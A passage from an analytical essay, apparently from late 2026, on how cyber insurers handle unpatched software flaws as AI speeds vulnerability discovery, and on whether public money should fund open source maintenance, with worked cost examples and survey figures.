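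The strictest clauses remove cover completely. Canadian Underwriter's *Why blanket exclusions for common vulnerabilities could harm cyber market* (2025) reports that some British and Canadian insurers denied claims over flaws with a severity score of 8 out of 10 that customers had left unpatched for 30 days. Coalition doesn't use such clauses. Its *Taking responsibility in the age of non-stop CVEs* calls them uncommon but notes several new ones, especially outside the US. Coalition gains customers by criticising its rivals' terms, but its main objection seems right. Its chief underwriting officer estimates that attackers ever use only 1% to 2% of published flaws, so a deadline based on severity alone makes customers hurry to fix many flaws that nobody will attack.

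A sliding clause reduces cover in steps the longer a flaw goes unpatched. Chubb (2021) gives customers 45 days to patch a published flaw, then shifts more of the loss to them at 46, 90, 180 and 365 days. The median time for a full patch in Verizon's latest figures is 43 days, just within the grace period.

The table breaks down a $500,000 claim. The first two rows use sample terms from Little Dog Tech, a small computer services firm, and the later rows use invented terms. Coinsurance is the share of the loss that the customer bears.

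| Flaw open for | Limit | Coinsurance | Insurer pays | Customer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 45 days | $1,000,000 | 0% | $500,000 | $0 |
| 46 to 90 days | $500,000 | 5% | $475,000 | $25,000 |
| 91 to 180 days | $250,000 | 10% | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| 181 to 365 days | $100,000 | 25% | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Over a year | $50,000 | 50% | $50,000 | $450,000 |

The falling limit costs the customer much more than the coinsurance does, so a customer who looks only at the percentages would badly underestimate the bill.

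Such clauses are meant to reduce moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care because somebody else pays for the harm. If fixing a flaw costs $10,000 and attackers have a 4% chance of using it during the year, a fully insured company gains nothing from the fix unless its insurer notices the flaw and raises the premium. Under the sliding clause, the company would bear about $267,000 of the loss from an attack, averaged over the possible dates in the year. Its expected cost without the fix is therefore about $10,700, so the fix is just worth making.

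The clause applies to only part of the backlog. In Chubb's version, the clock starts when a flaw has a CVE number and an available fix, according to HeroDevs' *Cyber insurance and end-of-life software*. It doesn't start for the thousands of flaws that maintainers know about but haven't patched, or for flaws on a vendor's private list.

A private list of flaws could still count against a company under another common clause. Hiscox excludes matters that the customer knew about before the policy began and could reasonably expect to lead to a claim. If a company ran an AI scan in May and bought insurance in June, its insurer might cite the scan report to refuse a claim. The company could answer that most flaws never lead to a claim, so it had no reason to expect one from any particular flaw on the list.

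### How many companies leave serious flaws open?

In a September 2026 survey of 1,300 people, mostly at companies with at least 500 employees, 54% of security leaders said their organisation knowingly leaves high- or critical-severity flaws unpatched at least sometimes (Hinton, 2026, *Half Of Security Leaders Knowingly Leave Critical Flaws Open*). Chainguard, which commissioned the survey, sells open source components that it has made more secure, and it concludes that companies should stop shipping flaws in the first place. The question also groups companies that once postponed a single patch with those that hardly ever patch.

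The share was 66% at companies with revenue of $1 billion or more and 27% at those below $250 million. Large companies run more software and are more likely to keep formal records of the risks they accept, while a small company may not know which flaws it has, so the gap probably doesn't mean that small companies are safer. Small companies more often blamed the difficulty of testing patches, and large ones more often gave priority to work that earns revenue.

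Chainguard warns that open flaws can lead insurers to deny claims, but gives no example. Hinton mentions a dispute that comes close. In 2015 the insurer Columbia Casualty went to court to avoid paying for a data breach at Cottage Health, a hospital group, partly over the group's statement that it regularly checked and maintained its security patches.

Companies seem readier to buy tools than to pay for the work of patching. In the same survey, 70% said it was easy to get money for AI-driven defence, and 39% had bought tools they hadn't yet put into use. Overall budgets are tighter, and median security spending didn't grow in 2026, according to a separate survey reported in Hinton (2026), *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink*.

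### Who buys, and who gets hit at the same time

Insurers also face adverse selection, which means the customers most likely to claim are the keenest to buy. If careful companies have expected losses of $5,000 a year and careless ones $20,000, an insurer that can't tell them apart might charge everyone $12,500. Careful companies then leave, and the insurer has to charge the rest $20,000.

AI scans could make this worse, because a company can now know far more about its own flaws than its insurer does. English law partly addresses this by requiring customers to disclose what matters to the risk. Under Coalition's policy, if the council had innocently left out something that would have doubled its premium, the insurers could pay only half of any claim. But having to disclose scan results gives customers a reason not to run scans.

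Hinton (2026) reports in *One In Three AI Suppliers Flagged For Critical Flaws* that some insurers use outside scans by the company Black Kite to decide whom to insure. Black Kite flagged a critical unpatched flaw at a third of 18,160 AI suppliers, but its research chief calls each flag a potential exposure, not a confirmed one. A company could therefore be refused cover, or pay more for it, because of a false alarm.

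An insurer's most dangerous problem is accumulation, in which one event causes many claims at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $500,000. If the attacks are unrelated, it can expect about 100 claims a year, or $50 million, and will rarely get more than 120.

The same risk could instead come from shared software, with a 5% chance each year that attackers use one flaw to hit 2,000 of the customers at once. Each customer's risk is still 1% and the average cost is still $50 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in 19 years out of 20 and $1 billion in the other, which would bankrupt it unless it held far more money in reserve.

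Making flaws easier to find probably raises the chance of a year in which one attack hits many insured organisations. Widely used code contains old flaws that few people had the skill to find, and attackers with similar AI tools will tend to find the same ones. Snape's *How Anthropic’s Mythos is fueling cyber risk aggregation fears* cites insurance analysts who expect that one widely used flaw could affect thousands of organisations at once. If the chance of a shared attack doubled to 10%, the insurer could double its premiums to cover the average cost, but it would still need the $1 billion in reserve. Defenders can use the same tools to remove shared flaws, so the risk may fall again if maintainers catch up.

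Insurers limit the risk of many claims at once mostly through their policy terms. Chubb sets separate limits for "widespread events", such as an attack through software that thousands of companies use. According to Risk & Insurance's *5 Ways Cyber Insurance Exclusions Are Creating Zombie Policies*, some insurers exclude any event that affects more than one organisation. The Oregon policy excludes state-backed attacks that do major damage to another country's essential services. Customers bear the losses these terms leave uncovered, at a time when many of them need help.

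An insured company may have the money for investigators but be unable to find any. Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms about October 2026, and most reported far more breaches, with many putting the rise at 30% to 100%. In *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Satter, 2026), the head of the Israeli firm Sygnia says it turned away as many victims in one day as in the first half of the year.

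### The market since April 2026

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, insurance brokers expected policy wording to change before prices did. Insurers can exclude a risk even when they can't estimate it well enough to price it easily. One broker in *Cyber insurers reassess AI exposure as Mythos shifts focus to policy coverage* (Garlick, 2026) thought insurers might exclude attacks that use AI, and that the Lloyd's insurance market might require all its members to do so.

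There is less evidence of actual changes. In June two brokers at WTW wrote in Airmic's *Will Claude Mythos impact the coverage and cost of cyber insurance?* (2026) that they saw no clear sign of exclusions aimed at AI. Most policies apply to an attack whatever tools the attacker used. The brokers expected insurers to ask harder questions about patching instead. Existing clauses on unpatched flaws also become stricter in practice if attackers move faster. Snape quotes another broker who had seen reports of insurers capping some AI-related losses.

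Cyber insurance prices kept falling well into the autumn. As of 6 October, warnings about AI cyber risk from JPMorgan Chase's chief executive hadn't yet affected what insurers charged (Sellers, 2026, *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*). Commercial insurance rates overall also fell 5% in the third quarter, the ninth fall in a row (Hemenway, 2026, *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*). Competition among insurers therefore explains some of the drop in cyber prices.

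Woods (2026), in *Viewpoint*, reports that the frequency of claims at the cyber insurer Coalition was fairly stable from 2022 to 2025. The clearest rise, 30% in late 2025, was in attacks on email accounts, which usually start by deceiving an employee rather than exploiting a software flaw.

By December, US cyber insurance rates had stopped falling. Rosanes (2026), in *US cyber rates plateau after 13 quarters of decline*, reports that the rating agency S&P expects they may rise in the second half of 2027, while European insurers' results are getting worse faster. October's breaches, including the theft of about $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, had not made rates jump. Weiss, in *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw?*, writes that prices did rise sharply as ransomware spread in the early 2020s, and that ransomware cost insurers about $500 million in 2019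 and $4 billion to $6 billion in 2025.

### Do insurers make their customers more secure?

Studies suggest that cyber insurers act only weakly as private regulators, though in theory they could charge careful customers less and refuse the worst. In 2019 Sasha Romanosky and colleagues examined American insurers' filings and found that many used very simple pricing, based on factors such as revenue and industry. Only the more sophisticated pricing took account of security measures. In 2021 researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded that cyber insurance had improved security less than policymakers hoped.

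The effect seems stronger when insurers are losing money. After the ransomware losses of 2020 and 2021, many insurers refused customers who protected remote access with only a password. This pressure eases when prices fall, because customers who dislike one insurer's demands can find another insurer.

Insurers have useful data on patching. In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan compared customers' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. Companies that patched high-severity flaws within seven days were about half as likely to have an incident. Only about a quarter of companies patched that quickly. Those companies are probably careful in other ways too, so patching alone may not have halved the risk.

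### Could insurers pay for repairs in advance?

Insurers have paid for prevention before. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured because an inspection cost much less than an explosion. Cyber insurers offer a similar service, but the customer still has to do the patching. CFC's *Cyber Proactive Response* (2025) describes warning customers about vulnerabilities before an incident, and Coalition monitors its customers' systems from outside.

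Small policies bring in too little money for insurers to pay for fixes. The council's annual premium would buy roughly two hours of an engineer's time. An insurer that paid for a larger customer's improvements could lose that customer to a rival a year later, and the rival would get the benefit.

Insurers have a better case for paying to fix flaws in shared open source code. The insurer in the accumulation example loses an average of $50 million a year to shared flaws. If 1,000 flaws are equally likely to cause that loss, fixing one saves $50,000 a year, five times the $10,000 cost of the fix. An insurer with only 200 similar customers would save $1,000 a year and wouldn't pay. Small insurers would need to pool their money, like vendors that share a library.

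If flaws are so plentiful that attackers can switch to another when one is fixed, as Rescorla feared, insurers would have to fund work on a large share of the flaws in a few widely used programs. The shortage of maintainers' time would also make a thousand fixes hard to complete, even if insurers paid for them.

### A government backstop

Under a backstop, the government pays part of insurers' losses above some level. Garlick's article raises the possibility of a cyber backstop like those for terrorism or flood. The US terrorism scheme, created in 2002, pays 80% of an insurer's losses above a deductible, but only for acts that the Treasury certifies as terrorism, which would exclude most criminal hacking. Britain's Flood Re, funded by a levy on home insurers, takes over the flood risk of the most exposed homes so that their owners can still buy cover. In 2023 the Biden administration promised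 to explore a federal backstop for catastrophic cyber events, but it left office without creating one.

A government backstop would let the insurer survive the $1 billion year. If the insurer paid the first $200 million and the government the rest, taxpayers would pay an average of $40 million a year for that one insurer. The government could charge a fee to cover this, as a private reinsurer would. Without a fee, it would be subsidising companies that leave flaws open, and the insurer would have less reason to press them to patch. The government could also limit the scheme to customers who meet patching deadlines like CISA's, although small companies would find those hardest to meet.

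Such a backstop still pays only for damage, and only for insured companies. Small and midsize businesses have been slow to buy cyber cover, according to Insurance Journal's *Cyber Rates Are Down, Risks Are Up* (2026). Governments may end up helping an uninsured company anyway if it is large enough. In September 2025, the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to protect Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers after a cyberattack stopped the carmaker's production. The company reportedly had no cyber insurance.

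## Should public money pay to maintain open source software?

A government could pay maintainers to fix flaws before an attack, instead of backing cyber insurers and paying afterwards. Germany, the EU and the US already pay maintainers on a small scale. The case for doing much more depends on why users of free software don't pay for it, and on whether money is what maintainers lack.

### Why free software is short of money

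Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for everybody else and nobody can exclude people who don't pay. Street lighting is the usual example. Open source software fits well, because downloads don't use it up and the licence lets anyone copy it. Sharma (2023), a law professor, writes that open source software as a resource "defies economic logic".

The economist Paul Samuelson showed in 1954 that a society should keep spending on a public good until the last dollar adds only a dollar of benefit to all users combined. Each user counts only their own benefit, so they stop paying much earlier, like the million users who each had five cents to gain from a patch.

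People still write a lot of free software because they need it themselves, enjoy the work or gain a reputation from it. Those motives explain new code better than maintenance. Few people enjoy reading 18 vulnerability reports in a day, so the shortage of volunteers is probably worst for the work that AI discoveries create.

### The $8.8 trillion estimate

The best-known estimate of what open source software is worth comes from *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), by the economists Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. They used scans of companies' code and of millions of websites to find which open source packages businesses use.

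They first estimated the cost of rewriting all those packages once. They used a standard formula to convert lines of code into months of work, then priced those months at average programmers' wages, which gave $4.15 billion. They then estimated the cost if free software vanished and every company had to rewrite each package it used. Multiplying each package's cost by its number of users gave $8.8 trillion, about 2,100 times as much. Companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software as they do now, a figure that Zorz (2026) also reports in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*.

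The larger figure probably overstates what users would lose. If a free library disappeared, a vendor would rewrite it once and sell copies, so thousands of companies wouldn't each have to rewrite it. On the other hand, the data leave out operating systems such as Linux.

Advocates of public funding, including Gates (2025) in a presentation on a European fund, often quote the estimate. But it measures total value, while a funding decision depends on how much value additional money would create. The estimate would be the same if every project already had all the maintainers it needed. The finding that about 5% of the developers created 96% of the value is more useful to a funder, because it means a fund could protect much of that value by paying relatively few people.

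### Who pays now

Companies cover most of the cost through their employees' time. A 2024 survey by GitHub, the Linux Foundation and Harvard researchers estimated that organisations put $7.7 billion a year into open source, 86% of it as labour. The estimate is rough because it was extrapolated from about 500 organisations.

Funding for open source is spread unevenly. Zorz reports that in 2024 the Linux Foundation took in $292 million, while the Apache Software Foundation, which looks after hundreds of projects, took in $2.4 million. The Linux Foundation also earns money from conferences and training, so not all of its income goes to maintenance. FOSS Force's *Open source powers the world, but who should keep it running* (2025) cites a survey in which almost three-quarters of projects had three maintainers or fewer.

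The dedicated funds are much smaller than the companies' contribution.

| Payer | Amount | What it mainly buys |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency | About €17 million in 2024 | Agreed maintenance work, audits, pay for some maintainers |
| EU grants through the Dutch foundation NLnet | 67 grants in June 2026, typically up to €50,000 each | Mostly new development |
| Alpha-Omega, funded by technology companies | Roughly $20 million since 2022 | Security staff at foundations, audits |
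| Anthropic, April 2026 | $4 million in donations, up to $100 million in usage credits | Foundations' security work, access to AI models |
| US government | Tens of millions of dollars for the CVE programme | Record-keeping |

The German agency, founded in 2022 as the Sovereign Tech Fund, signs contracts for specific work. In 2024, for example, it paid FFmpeg about €158,000, a year before the project's dispute with Google. It also pays for research on handling reports. Under a grant announced in October 2026, the Node.js project will sort vulnerabilities by risk and test whether it can fix some of them in public (OpenJS Foundation, *Sovereign Tech Agency Invests in OpenJS*). The agency's report *Bug Bounties and FOSS* advises funders to invest in maintenance first and to put the "bounty last". This advice fits curl's experience with its own bounty.

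NLnet's *67 Open Technology Projects awarded NGI grants* (2026) lists the EU's latest awards, for projects ranging from open hardware to social media software. If each grant were €50,000, they would total about €3.4 million. The EU has allocated about €800 million to open source in its current seven-year budget, but the Commission acknowledges that this funding does not focus on long-term maintenance.

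Alpha-Omega, a fund within the Linux Foundation, has made more than seventy grants. One pays for a security specialist at the Python Software Foundation, who can help many Python projects at once.

Most of Anthropic's gift is computing credits. Zemlin (2026) reports in *Introducing Project Glasswing* that Anthropic gave $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million to Apache, while the credits cover the whole project, whose partners include Apple and JPMorgan Chase. Credits can help maintainers sort reports and draft patches, but they don't pay maintainers for their time.

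The US government pays mainly for shared services and tools. It funds CVE, the worldwide system for numbering flaws, under a contract that came within hours of lapsing in April 2025 before CISA extended it. The system was left dependent on one agency's budget. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid nearly $30 million in prizes for AI systems that find and patch flaws. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to receive vulnerability reports and speed up patches. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) quotes a promise to use the government's "existing authorities and resources", which suggests no new money for maintainers.

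Companies provide more money when they can sell the result. Poireault reports that IBM and Red Hat have committed $5 billion to Lightwell, which secures open source packages for Red Hat's business customers. Other projects benefit only if the fixes reach the original code.

### How the money compares with the work

Leaving out computing credits, record-keeping and prizes, the dedicated funds that pay for upkeep and security come to roughly $30 million a year.

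If each vulnerability report takes a maintainer two working days at $100 an hour, or $1,600, clearing the 4,458 reports from Anthropic that had no known patch in November would cost about $7 million. Anthropic sends about 7,700 reports a year, which would add about $12 million annually. The existing funds could pay for this work if they spent much of their money on it.

But Anthropic is only one source of reports. If it sends a tenth of them, dealing with them all would cost about $120 million a year, four times the available money. Ordinary upkeep would cost more, at $300 million a year for two full-time maintainers per project, paid $150,000 each, across the roughly 1,000 projects that Anthropic has scanned.

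These are guesses, because nobody publishes the hours, but they suggest that the sum is small for a government and large for a volunteer. It would also be far less than users spend installing the patches, a cost that none of these funds covers.

### What the PHP flaws did to the argument

On 23 October 2026, two days after PHP's emergency release, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, argued that open source projects need more money and more people. Quintin (2026), in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, describes PHP as the work of a few volunteers in their free time and writes that "corporations should be contributing both". This appeal is addressed to companies, although it is sometimes read as a call for public funding. EFF proposed no amount and no way to collect the money (*Personal protection and open source maintenance as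 AI speeds up vulnerability discovery*, 2026).

The PHP Foundation, which funds the language's development, says that security work on PHP depends on a small group of developers it pays, with a little help from volunteers. It wants support from companies that build with PHP, from hosting firms and from governments.

The German agency had already spent public money on a security audit of PHP in 2024, which found signs of one of the two flaws. The maintainers couldn't find a way to exploit the flaw, so they worked on more urgent problems first. It stayed in the code until researchers using AI models rediscovered it in August 2026. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames both the security team's decisions and its lack of resources.

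This is good evidence that paying for discovery alone isn't enough. Mozilla designed an earlier fund with that in mind. According to Mozilla's *Help Make Open Source Secure*, the fund paid for audits, helped maintainers fix what the auditors found, and then paid to have the fixes verified. The first three audits dealt with 43 bugs.

### Europe's plans

A European fund was proposed before the autumn's incidents. GitHub's *We need a European Sovereign Tech Fund* presents a feasibility study that the company commissioned. The study, published in July 2025, proposed at least €350 million over seven years. The fund would identify the most critical dependencies, pay for their maintenance, security and improvement, and strengthen the wider community, according to Tech.eu's *Chronic underfunding of open source software poses strategic risk* (2025). European taxpayers' spending on maintenance would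 also benefit Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Maintainers, companies and campaign groups repeated the request for funding in May 2026 in OpenForum Europe's *European Industry and Civil Society Call for Open Source Maintenance Funding*.

Funding maintenance at European level makes economic sense because countries can free-ride on one another, just as companies do, and a larger payer keeps more of the benefit. Germany produces about 4% of the world's output. If the benefits of a fix spread in proportion to output, a €10,000 fix repays Germany only when it is worth at least €250,000 to the world. The EU produces about a sixth of the world's output, so it breaks even at about €60,000.

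In June 2026 the European Commission published an open source strategy that includes an Open Source Maintenance Instrument to pay for the upkeep of essential components. The Commission estimates that the whole strategy needs €2 billion over seven years, or about €286 million a year. It expects this money to come from both public and private sources, although people often describe the figure as a budget. The money also has to cover other work, such as business accelerators and a catalogue of European software. FSFE's *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026), from a group that campaigns for free software, compares the €2 billion with the €264 billion that Europe spends each year on proprietary software and services. In dri.es' *Europe turns to Open Source for independence*, Dries Buytaert, who created the website system Drupal, calculates that the seven-year total equals about three days of that spending.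 The comparison gives little indication of how much upkeep costs. On the rough figures above, €286 million a year would nearly cover upkeep if all the money went there.

The autumn's incidents have so far led to more discussion than funding. At a summit in Brussels on 16 November, a Commission official said that the EU agency ENISA would identify the open source dependencies most at risk, according to NGI Commons' *Digital Commons Policy Summit 2026* (2026). Days later, a cyberattack took some of the EU institutions' internal services offline. Slashdot's *Will AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Lead to Better Funding for Critical Open Source Projects?* (2026) quotes the head of the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, as saying "We're running on fumes". Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, doubted that people would care enough to act. The Commission is also weighing a €50 billion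 Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, but despite its name this would invest in AI and quantum companies, according to Stanciuc's *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum* (2026).

### Four objections

**Money can't quickly create people who know the code.** At the Brussels summit, Gemma Carolillo of the Commission said "we cannot buy resilience". New developers slow a project down at first because the experienced ones have to teach them, as Fred Brooks observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). But money can buy more hours from people who already know the code. If two volunteers each give ten hours a week and a fund hires both full-time, the project gets 80 hours instead of 20. This works only if the money is steady, since few people would leave a job for a one-year grant, and it doesn't work for volunteers who like the jobs they have.

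**Grants may lead companies to contribute less.** This worries me more for large projects like Linux than for small ones, since a library that gets nothing from companies has no contributions to lose. If public funding led companies to cut their $7.7 billion in annual contributions by 1%, the loss would be $77 million a year, more than twice what the dedicated funds now spend. A fund should therefore start with widely used projects that companies ignore.

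**Governments may steer the projects they pay for.** In October 2025 the Python Software Foundation turned down a $1.5 million US government grant for security work because the terms would have barred it from running diversity programmes. Europe's strategy could also distort spending. It seeks independence from foreign technology, which favours new European products, but the libraries that most need upkeep are often run from outside Europe. Contracts like Germany's reduce the risk of steering, because the agency pays for agreed work and the maintainers still decide what goes into the code.

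**Companies that profit from open source software should pay to maintain it.** This is EFF's position, and it seems fair, but getting them to pay is difficult. Before the Heartbleed flaw became public in 2014, OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, typically received $2,000 a year in donations, according to eWeek's *Will Open-Source Money Prevent the Next Heartbleed?*. The publicity brought in $9,000. About a dozen large technology companies then pledged at least $100,000 a year each for three years, which paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. So companies can pool money, but in that case they did so only after Heartbleed. Governments also use free software, so by the same principle they should pay something too.

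### Levies and procurement

A levy would make companies pay for maintenance without waiting for a disaster. A charge of 0.1% on Europe's €264 billion of proprietary software and services would raise €264 million a year, close to what the Commission wants for its whole strategy. Sharma reports that more than 97% of software uses open source, so a general levy would rarely fall on a company with no connection to open source. American farmers already fund shared research and promotion through levies, such as $1 on each head of cattle sold.

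Software companies would pass some of the levy on to customers. A company that already employs maintainers would pay twice unless it could deduct their salaries, and the deduction would give companies a reason to overstate how much they spend on maintenance. Someone would also have to decide which projects get the money, so the argument about steering applies to a levy too.

Governments could instead use their buying power, by favouring suppliers that contribute to the open source projects in their products or by requiring suppliers to send fixes back. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open source, asked the Commission for such an incentive and for guidance on tax relief for contributions, but by OSI's own scorecard it got neither. The strategy does encourage public bodies to buy open source, and some evidence suggests that this helps. Nagle found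 that after France told its agencies in 2012 to favour open source, French developers made nearly 600,000 more contributions a year than they otherwise would have. But more contributions can also mean more code to review, so the effect on maintenance is less clear.

The Cyber Resilience Act may create a third source of income, because it provides for voluntary security attestations. A foundation would check a library and attest to its security, and manufacturers that have to vouch for their components could rely on the attestation. If 50 manufacturers would each spend $10,000 checking the same library, the foundation could sell them the attestation for $2,000 each and raise $100,000. The code stays free, but the foundation can withhold the attestation from manufacturers that don't pay, which avoids the free-rider problem. Attestations would work best for libraries that many companies use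 in products they sell in Europe.

### Do funded projects fix flaws faster?

Nobody seems to have published a study that compares how quickly funded and similar unfunded projects fix their flaws. The available evidence is indirect.

The Atlantic Council's *O$$ security* (2024) looked for a correlation between projects' funding and their security practices. Practices such as reviewing every change are useful, but they don't show how long a reported flaw goes unfixed. Well-run projects may also attract more money, which would produce a correlation even if the money did nothing. A 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers on behalf of its customers, found that paid maintainers were 55% more likely than unpaid ones to follow important security practices, but it has the same problem.

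GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund gives projects $10,000 each, along with training. Its first 71 projects fixed more than 1,100 vulnerabilities that GitHub's scanner had flagged, or about $650 in grants per vulnerability. That is cheap, but GitHub had no comparison group, and scanner findings are often easier to fix than the flaws AI models now report.

OpenSSL offers the longest record. James Walden, a computer scientist who studied it in 2020, found that after Heartbleed the project gained developers, simplified its code and adopted better practices. He also concluded that the number of known flaws is a poor measure of a project's security, since people find more when they look harder. OpenSSL is under pressure again, and its team told Poireault that monthly messages to its security inbox had risen from about nine to roughly 70.

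A public fund with more suitable applicants than money could cheaply test whether its grants speed up patching. It could choose recipients by lot, then compare how many days funded and unfunded applicants took to patch reported flaws.
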